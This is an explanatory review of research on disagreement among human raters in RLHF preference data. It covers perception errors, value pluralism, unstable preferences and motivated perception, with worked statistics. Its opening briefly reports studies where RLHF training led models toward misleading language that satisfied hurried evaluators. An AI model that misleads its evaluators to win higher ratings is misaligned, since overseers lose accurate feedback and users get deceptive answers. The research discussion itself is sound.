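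A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the use of misleading language. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common. The satisfaction scores do not show whether the evaluators missed this language or noticed it and did not mind.

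### Biases that belong to one person

Some differences in perception seem to come from the person rather than from features of the task, such as time pressure and hidden logs. Wang, Manassi and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, showed 13 radiologists a simulated tumour for half a second against a real mammogram. Each radiologist then adjusted a second shape to match the one they had seen. They had no reason to prefer one shape to another, so their errors reflect perception and short-term memory, and hardly any preference.

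Each radiologist made 255 of these matches. The researchers randomly split each person's trials into two halves and compared the errors made on each shape. Errors correlated at 0.37 between halves from the same radiologist and 0.22 between halves from different radiologists, so each radiologist tended to misjudge particular shapes in their own way. Eleven untrained students showed the same pattern with lower correlations, 0.30 and 0.17, and were about as precise as the radiologists.

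In a second experiment, seven radiologists rated how real each of 100 scans looked, when half of the scans were AI-generated. They could hardly tell the two kinds apart, yet their errors on repeated scans had a correlation of 0.56 within a person and again 0.22 between people. This result is harder to read as pure perception. A radiologist who leans towards answering "real" will do well on every real scan and badly on every generated one, and that lean would make their errors look consistent. (Radiologists' skill and thresholds come up again under signal detection.)

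Both groups were small, and matching shapes is very different from judging chatbot answers. Still, the first experiment makes it hard to assume that one person's perceptual errors are random and will cancel out over many judgments. If a rater has similarly consistent reading habits, such as always skimming tables, their consistent choices could come from what they notice as easily as from what they prefer.

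### Errors that everyone shares

The correlation of 0.22 between radiologists is also informative, because it means that different people misjudged some of the same images in the same way. When a misperception is common enough, it produces no disagreement at all. Suppose a share m of raters miss an error and everyone who notices it changes their verdict. Two raters picked at random then disagree with probability

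2m(1 − m).

Two randomly chosen raters have an 18% chance of disagreeing whether 10% or 90% of raters miss the error, although in the second case the majority is wrong. If everyone misses it, the raters agree perfectly. Disagreement therefore understates perceptual error, especially when the error is widespread.

Disagreement can also rise when raters improve. If better instructions cut the share of raters who miss the error from 90% to 50%, disagreement rises from 18% to 50%. A developer who judges instructions by how well raters agree would reject this improvement. Filters that keep only the comparisons on which raters agree have a similar flaw, because they keep the answers that fooled nearly everyone.

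Such errors seem to be common in the experiments above. In the study by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model's training than before. Most people were vulnerable to the same persuasive features, and a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. The researchers could see this only because they had correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit, since agreement among the hurried evaluators would not have revealed it.

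### When the dissenting rater knows more

One objection is that this view is too quick to call a difference in perception a mistake. Suppose a message uses an ordinary word that a hostile group has adopted as a code for an ethnic minority. Nine raters miss the slur and find the message harmless, while the tenth recognises it and marks the message as hateful. A method such as Dawid–Skene would lower its estimate of her reliability because she disagrees with the majority, even though she is the only one who understood the message.

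The objection is right about the majority, but it fits the view well. In the terms of Lang and colleagues, all ten raters see the same o, but none of them can see what the writer meant. The tenth rater may think it 80% likely that the writer meant the slur, while the others have never considered the possibility. Unequal knowledge explains the disagreement without implying that the lone rater is wrong.

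One way to find out is to explain the code to the other nine raters and ask them to label the message again. Those who change their labels were missing a fact. Those who now understand the word and still call the message harmless differ from the tenth rater in their priorities, their thresholds or their reading of "harmful". The tenth rater might also withdraw her label if she learned that the writer was a child using the word in its ordinary sense.

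Special knowledge does not guarantee accuracy either. Someone who has often been the target of a slur will recognise uses that others miss, but may also suspect one where nobody intended it. In the tumour-matching experiment, the radiologists were no more precise than the students, and their personal biases were more consistent. Deciding whether the tenth rater is right therefore requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as how the group uses the word and what else the writer has posted.

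## The view that raters want different things

Raters would still disagree about some answers if they all had the same facts. The rater who chose the answer with the wrong dose because it was shorter already knew about the error, and pluralists think much of the disagreement over chatbot answers is of this kind. They argue that on style, caution, refusals and contested topics, there is often no single better answer, and people who fully understand both answers will still choose differently. In those cases there is no shared truth to recover, so averaging the ratings only gives the answer that suits the larger group.

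*Hidden Consensus* illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when the federation joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be a sensible answer, but training a chatbot with a reward model that favours one makes it drop the other. Pluralists object that a single score cannot distinguish a bad answer from a good one that fewer raters preferred, though they can accept that some unpopular answers are bad.

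In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about locally sensitive subjects. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of the answers overall, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a losing answer on coherent practical or cultural grounds.

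### Ten reasons for a split

*Diverging Preferences*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gives the most detailed account of why raters disagree. It uses two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* treats the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one and restores the disputed items that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

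The researchers counted a comparison as split if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. The researchers then read 100 split comparisons from each dataset and listed ten reasons for the disagreement, in four classes: the task, style, refusals and errors. When three of them applied the list separately to 50 new comparisons from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

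The table gives the share of split comparisons to which each reason applied. One comparison can have several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is added here and is not part of the original taxonomy.

| Reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the request has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% | Reading of the question |
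| Style: length | 38% | 44% | Priorities |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% | Priorities |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Priorities |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% | Priorities, or perception if a rater cannot follow the harder answer |
| Refusals: safety concerns | 16% | 0% | Priorities, or perception of the danger |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% | Perception of what the model can do |
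| Refusals: complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Priorities, or perception of the danger |
| Refusals: two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Priorities |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Error if a rater missed the mistake, priorities if the rater saw it and minded less |

Length is the most common reason for disagreement in both datasets. Refusals are a more common reason in MultiPref than in the other dataset, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. *Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual tastes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75% of them.

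The evidence that raters' own errors matter little is weaker. None of the ten reasons covers a careless click or a change of mind, so the researchers could not have detected occasion noise, however much there was. They also inferred the reasons from the answers rather than asking the raters. From the two answers about the medicine, they could have listed both length and an error as reasons, but could not have known which reason applied to which rater. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so the 38% and 44% would be more informative alongside the same percentages for comparisons on which raters agreed.

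### How a split can look like indifference

If the pluralists are right, pooling can hide strong preferences altogether. Suppose 60% of raters favour A with a score gap of +2, which is the same as log-odds of +2, and the other 40% favour B equally strongly, with a gap of −2. The share of choices that go to A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−2) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576.

A single Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.31 also gives 57.6%, so the pooled choices look exactly like those of a population in which everybody is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards A. It hardly matters which answer a chatbot gives that population, but giving everyone A in the divided population leaves 40% of people with an answer they clearly dislike.

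Agreement between raters can't distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one, because two randomly chosen raters would agree 51% of the time in either. Asking the same person twice would help. If the two judgments are independent apart from the person's own preference, a rater would repeat the first choice 79% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time in the indifferent one. But this would show only that raters differ in stable ways, and those differences could be in what they notice, as with the radiologists.

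Pooled choices also lose most of the information about how strong a preference is. If the minority's gap were −4 instead of −2, A's share would only fall to 53.6%. A would still win, although the average gap would now be 0.4 in favour of B. (Strictly, the gap measures how reliably people choose an answer, which may differ from how much they care about it.)

National polling averages can hide splits between groups in the same way. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 Merdeka Center survey of young Malaysians on privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment.

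Reward models often make the opposite mistake and treat a split among raters as a consensus. *Diverging Preferences* trained one model to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores. The model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters strongly favoured opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie.

One cause is that developers often train on the majority's choice, which treats a three-to-one vote the same as a four-to-none vote. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem, probably because a neural network learns which general features, such as length, raters tend to prefer across thousands of comparisons, and seldom learns that one particular pair is divisive. Using a small score gap to detect a split worked slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, as a later section explains.

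AI judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the comparisons that split raters and 73% of those on which they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts that looked most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark on which an AI judge scores chatbots. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred those that complied. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users think it should would therefore lose points.

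### Three psychiatrists

Style is an easy case for pluralists, since few people think a recipe has a correct length. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They did not know which model had written each answer. After practising together for 90 minutes, they separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

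The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor reliability. Ratings varied most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, differing from their average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

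In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to be explicit about their limits.

The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C explained that a high grade required a reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents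 none of them.

Random error is a poor explanation for a pattern this regular, but raters could also produce it by reading the question differently. The scoring guide required a "clear role statement" for a 4, and C may have applied these words more literally than A did. The researchers could test this by stating whether a referral to a professional is enough. The psychiatrists might then give similar scores, even if they still disagreed about what chatbots should say.

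Some of the disagreement may also come from missing facts about the patient. Psychiatrist B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and may imagine different people. An answer can suit one patient and harm another, so two psychiatrists with identical priorities could disagree until they learned more.

The reliability figures are also low because this version of the intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist scored every answer a point lower than the others, reliability would fall, even though all three would still prefer the same answers in pairwise comparisons. C wasn't strict about everything, however. C gave high harm scores, and 5 was the safest score in the guide, so unless C used the scale backwards, C thought the answers safer than the other two did. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret these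 scores as a sign that C saw more danger.

The study had only three psychiatrists, who rated each answer once, so it can't show how common these approaches are or how much of the disagreement was occasion noise. Experts don't always disagree this much about emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies for how much they soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. Agreement was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing. Experts may find it easier to agree on what a reply does than on whether it is good, which would fit the pluralist view. However, the two studies used different replies and different measures of agreement.

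### Safety ratings from different groups

Demographic differences are another common argument for pluralism. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, the same 104 US raters judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from seeing different text, as they can in PRISM. Another part covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

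*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race or gender alone had little effect on safety ratings, but the two combined had strong effects. Women reported more safety risks than men among White and South Asian raters, and fewer among other Asian raters. Dividing raters by both race and gender can leave few people in each group. For example, dividing the 104 DICES raters by five racial categories and two genders gives an average of about ten per group.

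*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets and found that demographics predicted DICES ratings only weakly. They better predicted ratings of how doctors talk to patients, where age mattered most. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, reported links between raters' labels and their demographics or politics that ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

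Much of the variation seems to lie within groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research showing that moral values and personal rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, though demographics are much easier to collect. Xu and Jurgens also warn against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

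### How much disagreement grouping removes

If values cause disagreement, people should agree more once researchers sort their labels by value. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, tested this in three ways. They grouped labels by the written reasons behind them, by a standard list of ten basic human values, or by raters' demographics. They measured disagreement as entropy, H, which is 0 when all labels match and 1 bit when two labels are equally common. The share of disagreement that grouping removes is then

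(H(labels) − H(labels within groups)) / H(labels).

In ValuePrism, a collection of moral verdicts on everyday situations, grouping the verdicts by reason or value removed 85% to 99% of the disagreement. But each verdict comes with a reason, such as a right to life, and the dataset does not identify any human raters. Verdicts that share a reason are likely to match, so the result does little to explain why people disagree.

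In the DICES results, grouping the human raters by gender removed only 2% of the disagreement. Adding ethnicity raised this to 21%, then age to 38%, location to 46% and education to 51%.

Splitting raters into smaller groups reduces entropy even when the groups are meaningless, so the last figure does not show that background explains half of the disagreement. Suppose a conversation's raters are evenly divided between "safe" and "unsafe", and a researcher sorts them into random pairs. About half the pairs will agree, so by this measure the sorting removes about half of the disagreement. Putting each rater in a separate group would remove all of it. Groups in DICES can be very small because its five characteristics allow 120 combinations and each conversation has only 60 to 70 raters.

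A fair test would compare the real groups with random groups of the same sizes. Parappan and Henao made a similar comparison when they trained models to predict the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model that used the real demographic groups scored 0.74, and one that used random groups scored 0.68. So demographics carry some information about how people rate, though much less than the 51% suggests.

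### From group differences to value differences

Even a large and reliable difference between groups' ratings can come from what raters perceive rather than what they value. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another recognise a coded slur like the one discussed earlier, and everyone who recognises it marks the conversation as unsafe while everyone else marks it as safe. The groups' ratings then differ by 40 percentage points, although their members want the same thing. Explaining the slur would close this gap, but not one caused by different values.

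Similarly, people who have often faced harassment may think a vague threat is more likely to lead to violence. That is a belief about the world, and it may well be accurate. Groups may also use words such as "harmful" differently. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images for harm to themselves and harm to others, and the two scores were closer for women than for men. The difference between men and women therefore depended on which kind of harm they were rating.

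Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said "unsafe" when most of the crowd said "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have noticed more or applied a stricter policy, so this disagreement does not by itself show a clash of values. Disagreement between demographic groups is ambiguous in the same way. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as a stand-in for social experience, which shapes both what people know and what they care about. They acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere beliefs from error.

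Their dataset could partially test this, because raters said whether they were familiar with each conversation's topic. A researcher could check whether group differences shrink among raters who knew the topic. The raters also answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe", so two groups may call the same conversation unsafe for different reasons. A gap between groups on the misinformation question would suggest a difference in knowledge more strongly than a gap on the political content question would.

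Looking for rules that only one group follows is less conclusive. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models to describe how each demographic group in DICES labels conversations. Rules that appeared for only one group were often just another way to describe labels that both groups agreed on.

Finding no difference between groups does not show that people share the same values, either. If 60% of men and 60% of women strongly favour A, and the rest strongly favour B, comparing men with women will show no difference. Fitting each rater's priorities separately, as some studies discussed later do, could reveal a split that no demographic category captures.

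## The view that perception and preference cannot be cleanly separated

The two-stage picture assumes that a rater has fairly settled priorities and perceives an answer independently of them. Critics doubt both assumptions. Some argue that many ratings express no settled preference, so the weights w_j describe nothing lasting. Others argue that people's values affect what they perceive, so the perceived attributes d_j already contain part of what w_j is supposed to add. If either argument held for every rating, a developer could not correct raters' mistakes while preserving their preferences.

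### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower over four years than over two, but it was about the same. Converse concluded that on such issues a minority held firm opinions and most others answered more or less at random. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern among people with real opinions. Either explanation could apply to a rater deciding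 whether an answer is "helpful".

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and the best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. Many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds, and pricing to the size of the prize. A rater might similarly choose A over B in a comparison but score B higher out of 100.

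Ghafouri and colleagues write rater a's preference about item x as 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference exists. The recorded response, r_a(x, c), also depends on the conditions c, such as the wording, the order of the answers and the time. One response is not enough to tell whether the preference or the conditions produced it, but repeating the item under different conditions can help. If a rater chooses A 75% of the time, they accept that this may be a weak preference worth training on. It would not be a preference for A if she chose whichever answer came first and A came first 75% of the time.

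### Contradictions in two datasets

To find out how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had contradicted themselves in PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 of 683 pairs inconsistent in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

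In PRISM, however, people rated answers, while the similarity score compares only prompts. A person can reasonably rate two answers to the same prompt differently, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

A check with other similarity cut-offs has the same problem. It used a much larger pool. At the 0.9 cut-off there were 43,933 PRISM pairs, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. The rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the cut-off was 0.6 or 1. This steadiness casts doubt on the result, because closer prompts should have received closer scores if the scores depended on the prompts. The pool probably consists largely of different answers to the same prompt, since the four answers to an opening prompt make six pairs.

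PluriHarms avoids this difficulty because people rated the prompts themselves. But its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed two versions of the same prompt into the final set.

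In 106 judgments of these four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points above the milder one. The appendix to the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues classifies these judgments as consistent, but the paper's headline figure includes them as inconsistent. Removing them from the inconsistent total lowers the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

The other three pairs, which make the same request in different words, give better evidence. On these, 16.7% of judgments differed by more than 30 points. Two requests about reverse-engineering an app had almost the same average score, 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those raters seem to have been unstable. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems are harder to interpret, because their averages were 80 and 65. The group as a whole rated one wording as more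 harmful, so some raters may not have understood that the other was equally dangerous, which would be a difference in perception.

The 15-point threshold is also easier to exceed than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however steady or erratic the person is. A rate near one third is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the changes are. In a wider PluriHarms pool, 14.7% of pairs were still inconsistent with a threshold of two standard deviations for each rater, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a bell curve. Some raters evidently change their scores by large amounts, although this pool also contains prompts that may deserve different scores.

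### The 44 repeated cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified each case by hand:

| Type of prompt | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a greeting | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
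| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Task, such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. But they considered the type of prompt when classifying cases, so the neat pattern in the table partly reflects their method. They also selected only cases with large differences, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. None of the four value-laden cases was a non-attitude, although they argue that the problem matters most for judgments about values.

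Some of these cases may be artifacts of the rating slider. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM scores bunch at 50 because some participants never moved the slider. Four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50.

Kirk and colleagues ran their own check on a different set of 44 cases in which the same participant had rated identical answers. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, and by 1 point or less in half the cases. When different people rated identical answers, the average gap was 35.4 points. This makes PRISM raters look much steadier, but nearly all the identical answers appeared side by side, which made it easy to score them consistently. Neither analysis can show how a typical participant would score the same answer a week later.

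### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. They defined inconsistency differently here, dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

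This measure can penalize careful judgment. The prompts within each theme vary in severity by design, yet a rater who scores mild and serious ones differently looks inconsistent, while a rater who gives every privacy prompt 30 and every child-safety prompt 90 looks perfectly consistent.

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that instability makes the pooled ratings too permissive. The gap may also arise because strict raters' scores for dangerous themes bunch near 100, which leaves little room for variation.

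The 18.6% figure is uncertain. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, so the useful figure would be how many more verdicts change when the less consistent half is removed than when a random half is.

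### Repeated moral choices

Asking people the same question many times is a better test of stability. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this by asking participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Each patient was described by a short list of facts, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, so participants had little opportunity to perceive the patients differently from day to day.

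When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people departed from their own usual choice about 1% of the time. For controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues put the figure at 10% to 18%, though their results for individual cases range from 10% to 14%. Someone who chooses A 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time, which is close to the rate of about a quarter that Xu and Jurgens cite for language tasks. She is still far from answering at random, since a person who tossed a coin in the larger study, where a case could appear 20 times, would depart from their more frequent choice about 41% of the time.

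People changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. They also took longer over the answers they later contradicted. Both findings are consistent with people having stable priorities but facing close calls, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts such changes when two scores are similar. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent.

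They also found signs that the priorities themselves changed. Statistical models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible choices, while models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%. For a simulated person who applied a fixed rule without error, the figure was 88%. That benchmark is rather strict, because a real person with fixed priorities and some ordinary noise in their choices would also fall short of it.

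Inconsistent choices between closely matched responses can still damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after reversing 30% of the choices in the data. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed comparisons were those with the smallest score gaps, while reversing those with the largest gaps did much less harm.

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty participants chose between AI answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

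Participants who didn't object to the switch may not have had firm reasons for their choice, but they may also have forgotten the wording or been reluctant to complain. Nine of them described the switch afterwards. The experiment shows that people's explanations are a poor guide to why they chose an answer, but not that they would choose differently if asked again.

### The rater's state

Random instability does the least damage because it averages out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that some instability may not be random. Raters who spend hours reading about abuse or self-harm might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, and colleagues working in the same conditions might shift the same way.

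Suppose a fraction f of judgments come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The pooled probability becomes

p = p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the probability without the shift. If f is 20% and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. More raters would only measure the 53% more precisely. The fitted score gap is then about 0.12. Training the language model can magnify this gap, depending on how strongly the developer penalizes departures from the original model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of producing the comforting answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

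These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from feedback raters. They propose checking whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Even if preferences drift, a tired or upset rater might be noticing less, wanting something different, or both.

### Seeing what one wants to see

The other argument draws on *They Saw a Game* (1954), a study by the psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril. They showed a film of a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they saw. From the same film, Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. Their averages for the Princeton team were similar, at 4.2 and 4.4 respectively.

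Students at the two universities could have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew the players. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan et al., 2012) addressed this problem by varying what people believed they were watching. All 202 American participants saw the same video of a demonstration. Half were told that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic. The others were told that the protesters opposed the US military's ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a recruitment centre. People with opposing values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked or threatened passers-by, and so did people with similar values who had been told different things about the protest. A rater's values could similarly influence whether they judge an answer about abortion to be accurate or balanced.

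Neither experiment shows whether people saw different events or only reported them differently. Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing* (2019). Thirty people in a brain scanner looked at blends of a face and a scene and said which was stronger. Before each picture, a bet gave them a financial reason to hope for one of the two. The bet's outcome depended on the picture, not on their answer, and they earned money for being correct, so honest answers paid best. They were still more likely to say that the one they hoped for was stronger.

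Leong and colleagues analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, "face" or "scene". Hoping to see one of them can move the starting point towards its boundary, which is a bias in responding. It can also make the incoming evidence favour that boundary, which is closer to a bias in perception.

For an evenly blended picture with boundaries at 0 and 2, starting at 1.2 instead of 1 makes the hoped-for answer 60% likely. Starting at 1 and adding a drift of 0.2 has the same effect if the evidence's random variation has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time. Response times distinguish the two biases. With the shifted start, hoped-for answers arrive about a quarter sooner than the others on average, while with the added drift both take equally long. Leong and colleagues found both biases. The drift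 bias also correlated with activity in the parts of the visual system that respond to faces or scenes, which is hard to explain as a mere change in reporting.

### Perception, judgment and response

The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl are sceptical of most such findings. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), they argue that these experiments often fail to separate seeing from judging, remembering, paying attention or giving the answer the experimenter seems to want.

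In one of their examples, Firestone and Scholl repeated a study in which people who had recalled an unethical deed rated the room as darker. This time, participants matched the room's brightness to a set of grey patches. If guilt made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect remained, so it could not have come from vision.

Their criticism applies well to the football match. Deciding that a tackle broke the rules is a judgment. Princeton students may also have watched Dartmouth's players more closely, and some may have wanted to blame Dartmouth. The criticism applies less easily to the experiment by Leong and colleagues, published three years after it, which measured response bias separately, although attention could still explain some of the effect.

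Much of this dispute does not matter for raters, however. Suppose a rater accepts a false claim in an answer because it flatters a politician she supports. Firestone and Scholl could say that the bias is in her judgment rather than her eyesight. But perception in the two-stage picture includes comprehension and inference, so a biased judgment about the claim still changes d_j. Their objection keeps perception separate from priorities only if she recognizes that the claim is false but marks it as true out of loyalty.

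### Words that describe and evaluate

Some questions use words that both describe and judge an answer. Calling an answer "harmful" means that it could damage someone and that this counts against it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called ideas of this kind, including "cruel" and "rude", *thick concepts*. Two raters can agree on everything an answer might lead a teenager to do, such as leaving a strict religious community, but disagree about whether it would harm her because they have different ideas of a good life.

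Li and colleagues told their participants to rate harm using "their own values and judgment", so a single number had to cover both perception and preference. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, which could reflect either one.

A natural solution is to ask separately how likely an injury is, how severe it would be, and how much that should count. Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought that description and evaluation could always be separated in this way. John McDowell doubted it, arguing that someone who did not share the point of view behind a word like "cruel" might be unable to tell which new cases it applied to. Dividing the question works well for an overdose, since nearly everyone counts liver failure as an injury, but less well for the teenager, because raters would disagree about what counts as an injury.

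### Blurred or meaningless

These experiments suggest that the distinction between perception and priorities is at least sometimes meaningful. Kahan and colleagues measured people's values with one set of questions and their beliefs about the protest with another. They could find that one influenced the other only because the two could be told apart. Similarly, Boerstler and colleagues could recognise unstable choices because the same people's choices were 99% stable on easy cases.

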